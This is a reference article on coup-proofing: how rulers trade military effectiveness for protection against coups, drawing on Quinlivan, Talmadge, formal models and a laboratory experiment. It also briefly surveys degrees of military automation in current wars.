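# Coup-Proofing, Military Effectiveness and Automated Forces

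## What is coup-proofing, and what would an automated army be?

Coup-proofing is what a government does to stop its own army from overthrowing it. A ruler who fears his officers may raise a second army to watch the first, rotate commanders before they gain a following, or give important commands to relatives. Such measures have helped some rulers stay in office for decades, through lost wars and economic ruin, but they also tend to produce armies that fight badly. Both effects stem from what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, which is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him.

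### Coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other insiders of the state to remove the sitting ruler. The definition excludes revolutions and invasions, which outsiders lead, so the fall of Idi Amin, whom the Tanzanian army drove from Uganda in 1979, does not count. It also excludes plots and rumours, because nobody has openly moved against the ruler and because governments sometimes invent plots to justify arrests. A coup need not involve bloodshed. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed.

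By this definition, there were 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, and 227 of them succeeded. They were most frequent in the mid-1960s. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists many more events, 1,161 from 1945 to early 2026, partly because it includes 281 conspiracies that Powell and Thyne would leave out. Coups are now rarer, but they still happen. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger to their running list on 29 August 2026.

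Arab states were once among the most coup-prone in the world. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the study of coup-proofing much of its vocabulary. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states from March 1949 to the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979. Both were still in office when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats that might have brought down other rulers. Quinlivan attributes their survival in large part to coup-proofing. He also mentions other reasons for the decline in coups, including the failure of military governments to solve their countries' problems and the prestige that officers lost when they were defeated in war.

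### What rulers do to prevent them

Coup-proofing, in Quinlivan's sense, covers all the measures a regime takes to prevent a military coup. He found five elements in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria:

1. reliance on family, ethnic and religious loyalties to fill the posts that matter most in a coup;
2. a parallel military, meaning an armed force outside the regular army whose task includes protecting the regime from it;
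3. several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watch the army and one another;
4. encouragement of technical expertise in the regular military;
5. enough money to pay for the rest.

The loyalties in the first element define what Quinlivan calls a "community of trust", the group whose loyalty a regime takes for granted. These groups are small. The Saudi royal family made up about 0.2 percent of the country's population, Saddam's tribe about 0.1 percent of Iraq's, and the Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, about 12 percent of Syria's. Men aged 20 to 39 were about 13.9 percent of Iraq's population, so Quinlivan calculates that a community with the same age structure needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 soldiers, roughly the lower ranks of one division, even if every man of that age serves. A trusted minority can therefore staff a palace guard and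 a secret police, but a large field army has to include people the ruler does not trust.

A parallel military gets round part of this problem. It only has to be strong enough to fight disloyal units near the capital, not to beat the regular army in a civil war. In practice, this means heavy weapons and a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry. But a parallel military can itself become a danger, as Asad discovered when he fell ill in late 1983. His brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that formed the largest force in Damascus, and Asad came to suspect him of wanting the presidency. Asad brought in other guard units, and the two sides faced each other in the capital in early 1984 until Rifaat gave way at a meeting between the brothers. The Iraqi regime had already learned a similar lesson about security services in June 1973, when Nazim Kzar, then its only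 security chief, nearly carried out a coup himself. Iraq's security agencies multiplied afterwards.

Quinlivan argues that the fourth element deters coups, though a ruler afraid of his officers might prefer them ignorant. He reasons that a well-trained officer can work out how much force he would need to defeat the parallel military. This is usually a lot, so a plot would need more units and more conspirators, and the security services would have more messages to intercept. Lutterbeck (2021), in *Coup-proofing in the Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) Region*, also includes professionalism, but because he links it to political neutrality. He adds pay and privileges for the military to the list. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, excludes such benefits from her definition because a better-funded army may be more content but is also better equipped to seize power.

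Three coup-proofing measures most affect how an army fights. Counterbalancing means dividing armed force among rival organisations so that none can seize power unopposed. The Saudi National Guard, for example, has garrisons between the capital and the regular army. Officer rotation, which is not among Quinlivan's five elements, means moving commanders often, as Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya, so that none builds a personal following in a unit. Loyalty promotion means putting kinship, sect, party or personal allegiance ahead of ability when choosing commanders. Saddam did this when he restaffed the Republican Guard, Iraq's main parallel military, with party members and men from his home town of Tikrit.

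These measures may not prevent coups as reliably as the long careers of Asad and Saddam suggest. Sudduth's review of the statistical work finds mixed results. In one analysis, states with larger paramilitary forces relative to their armies had fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, but the number of separate military organisations made no difference. In another, the likelihood of an attempt first fell and then rose as counterbalancing increased.

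### How researchers measure fighting power

Military effectiveness is how well a force turns its people and equipment into results in battle. Two armies with the same tanks can get very different results from them, so counting tanks does not measure effectiveness.

The crudest measure of military effectiveness is who won. Winning depends on numbers, money and allies as well as skill, and the winner is not always obvious. The military historian Bartholomees, writing in the US Army journal *Parameters*, observes that Saddam could claim the 1991 Gulf War as a victory because his regime survived, which had become his aim, even though his army suffered a huge defeat.

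Loss ratios come closer to measuring performance in the field. Sudduth describes a study by Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt of military engagements between 1965 and 1999 that measured the number of attackers killed for each defender killed. This ratio can be used to compare many wars, but it reflects weapons, terrain and the disadvantage of attacking dug-in defenders as well as skill.

Other researchers look at what an army can do. They separate basic tactics, such as using cover or keeping up fire on an enemy while comrades move, from complex operations, in which infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft must follow one plan and change it together when the enemy does something unexpected. An army can be capable of basic tactics but fail at complex operations. This approach requires detailed histories and a fair amount of judgement, but it is the most useful for studying coup-proofing because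 it can connect a failure in battle with a particular cause, such as commanders who had never trained together.

### Four degrees of automation

An automated force is one in which machines do most of the work of soldiers. Such forces can vary widely in how much human help they need, and this matters a great deal to a ruler who fears a coup, because he has to trust every person the force still needs.

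| Degree | What the machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory software | Combine reports and sensor data, suggest targets or plans | Make the decisions and do the fighting |
| Remotely operated weapons | Move and fire on command | Steer, aim and fire over a radio link or cable |
| Supervised autonomy | Navigate, recognise targets or finish an attack alone | Choose or approve the attack, and override the machine if necessary |
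| Autonomous units | Find, select and attack targets with no operator | Set the task in advance; build, program, supply and repair the machines |

Each row describes a way of using a machine, and the same machine can be used in more than one of these ways. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air for a target and then crashes into it. Depending on the mission, a human may authorise the strike or the software may carry it out alone. Partly for this reason, the labels remain in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

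Armies already use advisory software widely, but an army that automates nothing else is still made up of soldiers. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence and targeting, a formal programme with its own place in the budget process. Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through chatbots. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses both systems.

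Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, but the war is less automated than this suggests because people operate most of them remotely. CSIS counts three to six people involved in a single hit by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Besides the pilot, there may be someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack.

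Ground robots also save operators' lives without drastically reducing the number of personnel, because people still steer most of them from a distance, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that such robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. In April, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a Russian position with drones and ground robots alone, though experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) regarded the announcement as mainly a public relations move.

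Supervised autonomy is also in use, mostly for single steps of an attack. The best-developed example is software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. A pilot normally needs a steady radio link until impact, and jamming often breaks it. An earlier CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. According to The Decoder's account of the report, the software raised hit rates from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. A guidance module costs $50 to $100, and training takes between half an hour and a day. The report still treats fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight of attacks as critical.

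US policy counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. By that definition, autonomous weapons have existed since at least the late 1980s, when Israel deployed the Harpy, a munition that seeks out radars. But a munition that finds one radar is far less capable than a unit that could hold a road or guard a palace. CSIS concludes that no one has fielded drones with autonomy from start to finish and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, yet later in the same analysis it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Russia probably has individual drones that can pick their own targets, but no formation that could operate without people.

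Ukraine may have gone as far in a single test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an account from Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He says that around mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and attacked with no human decision. The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

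The United States is spending heavily on autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $54 billion. The command that would use these weapons is still being planned. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials were still setting deadlines for the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

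### The central question

A ruler who coup-proofs his army gives up fighting power because the people who could win his wars could also remove him. Machines have no tribal or family ties and no political ambitions. If they did most of the work of soldiers, could a ruler have forces that were both loyal and competent? No state has an army automated to that degree, so any answer has to combine the record of human armies with conjecture about machines. The answer will depend largely on the controllers, meaning the developers, holders of access, operators and maintainers who can change what automated forces obey or whether they work at all. A ruler might need far fewer controllers than he now needs soldiers, but he would still have to decide whom to trust.

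## Why can a ruler not just pick officers who are able and loyal?

Some officers are both able and loyal, but a ruler cannot tell which ones, and an officer who is loyal this year may have good reasons to be disloyal next year. The theory of coup-proofing starts from four premises about rulers and officers. If any one of them were false, a ruler could have a strong army at much less risk.

A ruler needs an army. Without one, he would have no generals to fear, but invaders, rebels or a crowd outside the palace could remove him.

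Officers who can communicate securely, keep their soldiers disciplined and act without waiting for orders are better at fighting wars, but also at carrying out coups. A coup usually takes little fighting. The plotters seize a few prominent places, such as the palace and the radio station, and try to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. They need to trust one another, and other soldiers need to take them seriously. Whether military training gives officers these advantages is disputed.

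A ruler cannot observe loyalty directly. A plotter behaves like a loyal officer until the coup begins, and a plot can be very small. Four junior officers began the 1994 coup in Gambia. Rulers rely on kinship and sect partly because these are visible, but they are only rough guides to loyalty. In Syria, Hafez al-Asad's own brother Rifaat challenged him for power in 1984.

Finally, neither the ruler nor his generals can make a promise that anyone will enforce. A ruler can offer his generals money and promotion in return for loyalty, but no court will make him keep his word once the danger has passed. Nor can anyone hold the generals to a promise never to use their weapons against him. Even threats of punishment can lack credibility when the ruler needs the people he is threatening. After a failed coup in Thailand in 1981, the 52 members of a faction known as the Young Turks spent five weeks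 in detention, apologised at a ceremony and rejoined the army.

Some evidence suggests that promises matter. Across 160 countries between 1980 and 2010, governments that had signed defence cooperation agreements with other states had significantly lower odds of a coup attempt. One explanation is that these agreements commit resources to the army that the government cannot easily take back and that a coup would put at risk. Governments that sign agreements may also be more stable to begin with, so the correlation is only suggestive.

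### Able subordinates know when betrayal pays

Paying able people well may not be enough to keep them loyal. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their model, a plotter who may or may not be strong enough to succeed tries to win over the ruler's deputy, the vizier. An able vizier can tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he joins only the promising plots. A mediocre vizier cannot judge the odds and may find it safer to stay loyal every time.

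Suppose, using invented numbers, that no plot can succeed without the vizier, that one plotter in five is strong, and that a strong plotter wins 60 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent. The vizier gets 1 unit of reward for staying loyal, 3 for joining a plot that succeeds and nothing for joining one that fails. If he cannot tell the plotters apart, the average chance of success is 20 percent, so betrayal is worth 0.6 to him, less than the 1 he gets for loyalty, and he stays loyal. An able vizier wants the same things and is more dangerous only because he can tell which plotters are strong. When he meets a strong one, the chance of success is 60 percent, so betrayal is worth 1.8 and he joins.

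The ruler could offer the able vizier 2 units instead of 1. But the vizier has to believe he will get them, and a ruler who has just survived a plot may prefer to keep the money or get rid of a deputy who now knows how valuable he is. The threat of punishment is also weak, because a ruler can punish traitors only if he survives. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak and vulnerable ones, hire mediocre people who will stay loyal instead of able ones.

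The model is deliberately simple. One of its two authors calls it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. It is also about advisers in general, and a vizier's ability to judge a plot differs from a colonel's ability to command a brigade. Still, the model shows that competence can endanger a ruler even if it does not help the plotters fight.

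Egorov and Sonin add a feedback loop in a later model, where repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises his stakes, presumably because he would have more to fear if he fell. He then puts loyalty further ahead of competence, and so has fewer people around him who can prevent a disastrous decision. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on another model, in which the deputy can try to take the ruler's place through a palace or military coup. This deputy is more like a general, who may not need an outside plotter to approach him.

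### When an enemy keeps the army loyal

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a ruler who faces a serious threat can build a stronger army without a matching rise in the risk of a coup. Generals who overthrow him must still defeat whoever was threatening the state, so a dangerous enemy makes the ruler's job less attractive to them. The paper therefore disputes what the guardianship dilemma seems to imply, that a threatened ruler is in the worst position because he most needs a strong army.

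Coups still happen in this model because rulers and officers may disagree about how serious a foreign threat is. Officers often know more about the threat than the ruler does. If he overestimates it, he builds a large army for a war that his officers do not expect to fight, and they have less reason to stay loyal than he supposes. Coups in the model therefore result from uncertainty about the threat rather than from the threat itself.

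This may be too optimistic about how rulers behave. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) argues that fear of a coup often outweighs even intense foreign threats when a regime decides how to organise its army. External danger changes the regime's priorities slowly and partially, if at all. Talmadge predicts that coup fears will dominate where political institutions are weak and civilians and soldiers have a history of conflict. The two arguments are partly compatible. A foreign enemy may make generals more loyal without the ruler being able to see it, and a ruler who has watched several predecessors fall to coups is unlikely to rely on the generals' strategic good sense.

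### The option of standing aside

A disloyal army can also bring down a ruler without a coup, by doing nothing while rebels or protesters overthrow him. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, models an army with both options and argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because of the second.

He argues that a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, since the new rulers will need one too. Its officers can expect to keep their careers whoever governs, so they have little reason to fight for the present ruler. Officers who owe their posts to the ruler's favour have much more to lose. Competence is therefore less valuable to the ruler than it seems, because the army most capable of defeating an uprising may be the least willing to do so. This holds even if the army would never attempt a coup.

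Paine identifies an important exception, which arises when the outsiders are radicals who threaten the whole elite, including officers. A competent army will then fight for the ruler because it too would be destroyed. Rulers should therefore favour competence only in narrow circumstances. McMahon and Slantchev find that a stronger enemy makes the army more loyal, but in Paine's model loyalty depends on what the enemy would do to the officers if it won. A moderate opposition with a large following could be more dangerous to a ruler than a smaller revolutionary movement.

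Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, also argues that dictators prefer incompetent subordinates because such people have worse alternatives. A person whom no other employer or successor government would want has the strongest interest in keeping the dictator in office.

### How much competence should a ruler want?

A small model can show how these dangers add up. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

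Let *c* be the army's competence, from 0 for a useless army to 1 for a fully competent one. An outside threat arises with probability *t*, and the army repels it with probability *c*. The army overthrows the ruler with probability *b* times *c*², where *b* is the coup danger, the chance that a fully competent army would overthrow him. The ruler has to survive both dangers, which the model treats as independent:

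Survival = (1 − *bc*²) × (1 − *t*(1 − *c*))

The first bracket is the chance that no coup succeeds, and the second is the chance that no outsider defeats the ruler. More competent officers lower the first chance and raise the second.

Take an outside threat of 0.3 and a coup danger of 0.4. With a useless army, the ruler survives with probability 0.7, because nobody can stop an outsider. With a fully competent army he survives with probability 0.6, so he would actually be better off with the useless one. He does best in between. Setting the derivative of the survival formula to zero gives

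*t* − 2*b*(1 − *t*)*c* − 3*btc*² = 0

and the solution is a competence of about 0.42, which gives him a survival chance of about 0.77. He has cut the chance of a coup from 40 percent to 7 percent by accepting a 17 percent chance that an outsider will defeat him. An army built in this way would look badly run to a foreign general, although it is the best one this ruler can choose.

| Outside threat *t* | Coup danger *b* | Best competence *c* | Chance of a coup | Chance of defeat by outsiders, if no coup | Survival |
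|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

When the coup danger falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of a coup rises from 7 to 11 percent. The ruler uses his greater safety to build a better army, which brings back some of the risk. For the same reason, a low number of coups does not prove that a country's officers are loyal, because the ruler may have made them too weak to try.

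The ruler will choose a fully competent army despite some danger of a coup, as long as that danger, *b*, is no more than *t*/(2 + *t*), where *t* is the outside threat. When the outside threat is 0.3, the limit is 0.13. At a coup danger of 0.1, he therefore chooses full competence, accepts a 10 percent chance that the army will overthrow him and survives with probability 0.9. A more threatened ruler will tolerate more danger, but even if an outside attack were certain, the limit would be one third.

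These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the chance of a coup rises with the square of competence, so that early gains in skill add little danger and later ones add a lot. If the chance rose in proportion to competence, the ruler in the first row would choose a competence of only 0.08, and the threshold for full competence would be 0.23 instead of 0.13. There is no good evidence for either assumption. In both versions, the ruler holds competence down when the coup danger is high and stops doing so before the danger disappears.

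The published models give reasons to change the formula. If McMahon and Slantchev are right, *b* should fall as *t* rises, so the last row of the table is too pessimistic. Paine's argument affects the second bracket, because a competent army may choose not to repel an uprising even if it could. Suppose the army's chance of saving the ruler is *c*(1 − 0.8*c*), so that its willingness to fight declines as its competence grows. Then the best competence for the ruler is about 0.63, short of full competence, even with no danger of a coup.

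### Does skill make officers dangerous?

All of this assumes that *b* is positive, meaning that a more skilful army is more likely to overthrow the ruler. Quinlivan argues instead that expertise deters plotters, because trained officers can see how large a plot would have to be.

Talmadge quotes this argument but rejects it, arguing that regimes afraid of coups often keep officers from developing expertise, because that expertise threatens them. They restrict training exercises, for example, and demote or punish capable officers. Talmadge therefore sees a much more direct trade-off between preparing for war and preventing coups than Quinlivan does. His argument implies that a ruler could become safer by training his officers.

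Saddam Hussein's behaviour suggests a way to reconcile Quinlivan's and Talmadge's arguments. During his war with Iran he accepted large amounts of advanced foreign weapons but refused to send soldiers abroad for the training they needed, because he feared that they would become a threat at home. Quinlivan writes mainly about technical skills, and knowing how to maintain a radar or aim a tank gun is of limited use to a plotter. Talmadge writes about armies that practise large operations together and let field commanders make decisions, which gives officers experience of co-ordinating several units without supervision. A ruler could reasonably encourage technical skill but fear officers who have that experience. His army would still be weak, because complex operations depend on co-ordination.

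The two arguments also differ in that Quinlivan describes how officers respond to expertise, while Talmadge describes how rulers respond to it. A ruler who suppresses training for fear of a coup may be mistaken about the danger. Whether he is depends on whether better-trained armies attempt more coups.

### Foreign training and coups

Savage and Caverley (2017) tested this with data on officers trained by the United States, covering 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. They focused on International Military Education and Training (IMET), a US government programme that pays to train foreign officers. Courses range from a few weeks in the officer's own country to a year in the United States. IMET teaches respect for human rights and civilian control of the military, so if any training makes officers more obedient to civilians, this programme should.

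In the simplest comparison, the yearly chance of a military-backed coup attempt was 2.7 percent in countries that had received no IMET training the year before and 5.3 percent in countries that had received some. If these rates stayed constant for a decade, about 24 percent of armies without the training and 42 percent of those with it would make at least one attempt.

Countries that receive training differ from those that do not, so Savage and Caverley also ran regressions that controlled for national income, economic growth, civil war, military spending, past coups, how divided the ground forces were, and other factors. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the number of officers trained, or in the money spent on them, roughly doubled the predicted probability of a coup attempt. The predicted probability of a successful coup rose by only about 0.8 percentage points, but this was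 an increase of around 150 percent. A second analysis, which matched countries that received training with similar countries that did not, also linked training to more attempts.

Two further results support their explanation. Other US military aid had no significant effect on coups. Savage and Caverley reason that a government that receives weapons or money can spend what it saves on coup-proofing, whereas officers keep the knowledge they gain from training. Training was also unrelated to coups that the military did not back. If it had been associated with those coups too, general instability would have been a more likely explanation.

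Reverse causation seems unlikely, because the United States often suspends training after a coup and must do so when soldiers overthrow an elected government. Countries with recent coups, which are at higher risk of another, therefore tend to receive less training, which should make training look safer than it is. Some hidden difference between countries could still explain part of the result. The programme also chooses officers partly for their "leadership potential", and these officers might be more likely to lead coups whether or not they trained in the United States. Earlier work by Ruby and Gibler, which looked only at senior officers in US war colleges, linked foreign training to fewer coups.

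It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from military skill. Amadou Sanogo, who led the 2012 coup in Mali, had taken the basic training course for US infantry officers and studied intelligence in Arizona. But he had also learned English in Texas and became popular with ordinary soldiers as an English instructor at home. He wore the insignia of the US Marine Corps, which signaled his foreign connections. The German-trained officers who led a 2008 coup in Guinea used German to communicate with one another. Such advantages help a plotter win over other soldiers and keep a secret, but would do little for an army in battle. The study is therefore good evidence that foreign training endangers rulers, but weaker evidence that officers' fighting ability does.

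Nearly all governments eligible for IMET take the training anyway, which makes sense if they expect a better army to be worth a small extra risk. They may also underestimate the risk, since a 5 percent yearly chance of a coup is easy to ignore.

### A laboratory test

Historians cannot easily tell how the same ruler would have chosen his generals if a coup had been impossible. A laboratory experiment can test this, but with volunteers in place of rulers. Bausch (2018), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, had people play leaders and generals in groups that fought a war in every round, with the leader required to delegate the fighting to a general. In one version, generals could attempt a coup, in another the group elected its leader, and in a third the leader could not lose office. Bausch had Iraq under Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki in mind as a real example.

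In the part of the experiment on loyalty promotion, the leader could choose a general from her own subgroup, who had less to gain from overthrowing her, or one from outside it, who might be more likely to win the war. Bausch gave coups a fixed chance of success, based on Powell and Thyne's finding that about half of real coups succeed. Leaders who could lose office to a coup chose the loyal but less able general more often than leaders in the other two versions.

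In the coup version, leaders sometimes passed over a general from their own subgroup even when that general was the best available. They appointed such generals 92.4 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent in the other versions. Bausch suggests that some of these generals had already attempted a coup and lost the leader's trust. Elected leaders made 21 choices that were not the best for the group, but one participant made six of them. Without that person, elected leaders chose the best general 92 percent of the time.

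The other part tested officer rotation. A general gained experience from each war, even a lost one, which made him more useful in the next war and more dangerous to the leader. The best policy for the group was to keep using the most experienced general, but leaders who faced a possible coup were more likely to rotate their generals so that none became too powerful.

Every round included a war, so choosing a worse general always put leaders at a disadvantage. Real rulers can go for years without a war, so they may be even more tempted to put loyalty first. The leaders and their generals also did not disagree about how dangerous the enemy was, so coup-proofing can arise without the misjudged threats that cause disloyalty in McMahon and Slantchev's model.

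Bausch wrote the danger of skilled officers into the rules of the game, so the experiment cannot show that they are dangerous in real life. Even within the game, the generals did not behave quite as the theory predicts. Strong generals had a better chance of a successful coup, but they were only slightly more likely than weak ones to attempt one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Leaders nonetheless gave up fighting power to guard against strong generals.

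## How do coup-proofing measures weaken an army in battle?

The leaders in Bausch's laboratory could weaken their armies only through their choice of general, but real rulers also decide how much their armies train, who may give orders and which officers may talk to one another. These decisions mostly damage cooperation between units. A coup-proofed army may have brave soldiers, modern tanks and some excellent battalions but still be unable to make them fight together.

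In *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, Talmadge (2011) says that an army in battle has to keep its units together under fire, use basic tactics and carry out complex operations. She argues that how well it does these things depends on how its political leaders handle promotion, training, command and information.

### The four practices

Promoting officers for loyalty does the least harm when the ruler still chooses the ablest people from the group he trusts, because the army then loses only the talent outside that group. In the worst case, he removes officers because they are good. A general who wins battles gains admirers among his troops and fellow officers, and the ruler may remove him because those admirers could support a coup. Such removals leave the army short of people who can plan a large operation. Soldiers may also take fewer risks for a commander appointed for his family ties,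 because they have reason to doubt that he knows how to avoid wasting their lives.

Training worries rulers because an exercise can look much like the start of a coup and gives armed troops an innocent reason to be on the move. A 2015 essay in Defence in Depth points out that a general whose armoured division has live ammunition for practice could use it to attack the presidential palace. Regimes afraid of coups therefore ban live-fire exercises, keep exercises small or forbid them near the capital.

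If a regime bans only large exercises, soldiers can still learn to shoot and use cover, but they cannot learn combined arms, which means using infantry, tanks and artillery to make up for one another's weaknesses. In an attack, for example, shelling keeps the enemy's anti-tank crews under cover while the tanks advance. Gunners and tank crews have to practise the timing together, because shelling that stops too early lets the anti-tank crews fire on the tanks, and shelling that goes on too long hits the gunners' own side. A regime that restricts small exercises as well may end up with soldiers who cannot even handle their weapons properly.

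The ruler also keeps most decisions for himself, so that no brigade can move on the capital without his approval. This means that brigades also need his approval before they can exploit a gap in the enemy's line. Such an army can still carry out an attack that headquarters has planned in detail, but it struggles when the enemy does something unexpected, because officers on the scene have to wait for orders from people who cannot see what has happened.

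A ruler who fears a coup keeps some authority for himself and divides the rest among commanders with overlapping responsibilities. He may also control important units personally. Tanks and infantry in the same valley may then answer to different people, with nobody there who can order them to support each other. Rulers may also divide an army this way for reasons other than fear of a coup. Talmadge notes that separate regional commands make sense for fighting guerrillas, though they cause the same difficulties in a conventional war.

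Coup-proofing restricts how officers share information, because officers who can exchange battlefield reports can also exchange plans for a coup. A regime may forbid officers to meet without a political official present, or monitor the messages between units. A brigade that runs into a new kind of ambush may then have no quick way to warn the brigade next to it. Reports to the ruler also become unreliable, because his intelligence services look for disloyalty rather than tactical weakness, and an officer who reports a defeat may be blamed for it. Talmadge calls this a "shoot the messenger" climate. The ruler then plans his next operation from overly optimistic reports, and he may never learn that his own restrictions caused the last defeat.

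Talmadge combines the four practices into four types of army:

| Type | Practices | Performance | Talmadge's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Promotion on merit; realistic training for small and large units; freedom for field commanders; open exchange of information | Capable of complex operations | Israel in 1967; Germany in the Second World War |
| Adequate | Promotion for both loyalty and merit; no large exercises; more central command; some limits on contact between units | Good basic tactics, but no complex operations | Egypt in 1973; China against Vietnam in 1979 |
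| Mediocre | Promotion for loyalty alone, with purges of able officers; little training; central and divided command; fear of reporting bad news; harsh punishment for retreat | Some cohesion, but little tactical skill | The Soviet Union just after the purges of the late 1930s |
| Poor | The same as a mediocre army, but without the punishment | Collapse on contact with the enemy | Some Iraqi units in 2003; some Argentine units in 1982 |

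A mediocre army stays together largely because its soldiers expect their own officers to shoot them if they run, so an army can resist stubbornly without being skilled.

Talmadge does not regard political control as harmful in itself, because a leader can interfere just as much to make an army fight better, for instance by insisting on harder training or dismissing generals who lose. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, kept intense personal control over his officers and still had an effective army.

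### What a unit loses when its commander keeps changing

Talmadge treats officer rotation as one more way of dividing command. Rulers rotate officers to keep them from building a personal following, but such a following is also useful in battle. Soldiers are more likely to hold an exposed position for a commander whose judgement they have seen. He can also use them better if he already knows which of his captains can work alone and which need detailed orders, but a newcomer has to learn this during the fighting.

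Rotating officers does more damage when more people have to work together. Suppose an attack depends on four officers: a brigade commander and the heads of his tank, infantry and artillery battalions. If each changes post once a year, at different times, the team loses a member every three months on average. If the army holds one large exercise a year and war could begin at any time, on average about half of the officers who took part in the last exercise will have left by the time war starts. With three-year postings, only about one in six will have left. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why rotation hurts complex operations more than basic tactics, which a platoon can keep practising whoever commands the brigade.

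Armies with no fear of coups also rotate their officers, usually to give them broader experience. They can limit the damage from rotation through common training, so that a new commander's unit already works the way he expects. A regime that also restricts training gives up this remedy. Rulers who rotate officers for fear of a coup tend to use other coup-proofing measures too, so it is hard to tell how much of an army's poor performance comes from rotation alone.

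### What a parallel military takes from the regular army

Units of a parallel military are often better than regular units. They have better weapons, and higher pay keeps their soldiers in service longer, which leaves more time for training. According to Quinlivan, coup-proofing does its damage above the unit level, in three ways.

Parallel forces monopolise some of the army's key capabilities. Syria, for example, put its special forces into a large formation that also protected the regime, so the field army could use them only if the regime released them. This arrangement can work when an operation is planned well in advance under a commander the ruler trusts, but it is likely to fail when events move quickly and nobody is sure who is in charge.

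Parallel forces also serve as the reserve, the troops that a commander keeps back to exploit a success or stop a defeat. Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria station most of their regular forces on the borders and along invasion routes, so the guard units are the only ones that can easily move. A ruler who sends them to the front gives up some of his own protection. Syria and Saudi Arabia had no headquarters to command their reserve as a single force, so its units had to join the battle one at a time, under local commanders.

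Finally, parallel forces get new equipment first, and the regular army has to wait.

Talmadge thinks a strong guard is unlikely to let a ruler leave the regular army alone, because even a very good guard cannot be certain of beating an effective professional army. Regimes with large parallel forces therefore usually take other precautions.

When Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, it kept its best tanks with units held in reserve. Just before the war, the Soviet Union had supplied several hundred new T-62s to both Syria and Egypt. Egypt gave its T-62s to brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the fighting in Sinai. Syria gave its T-62s to the 1st and 3rd Divisions and the Republican Guard. Three infantry divisions made the first assault without T-62s, though they had surprise and a detailed plan.

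Nearly all the T-62s eventually fought, in increasingly desperate attempts to break through. The guard joined the battle as a single brigade, although Syria was fighting with whole divisions. It seems to have lost many of its tanks on the third day, when two of its battalions attacked on their own. The Israelis judged their performance "very mediocre".

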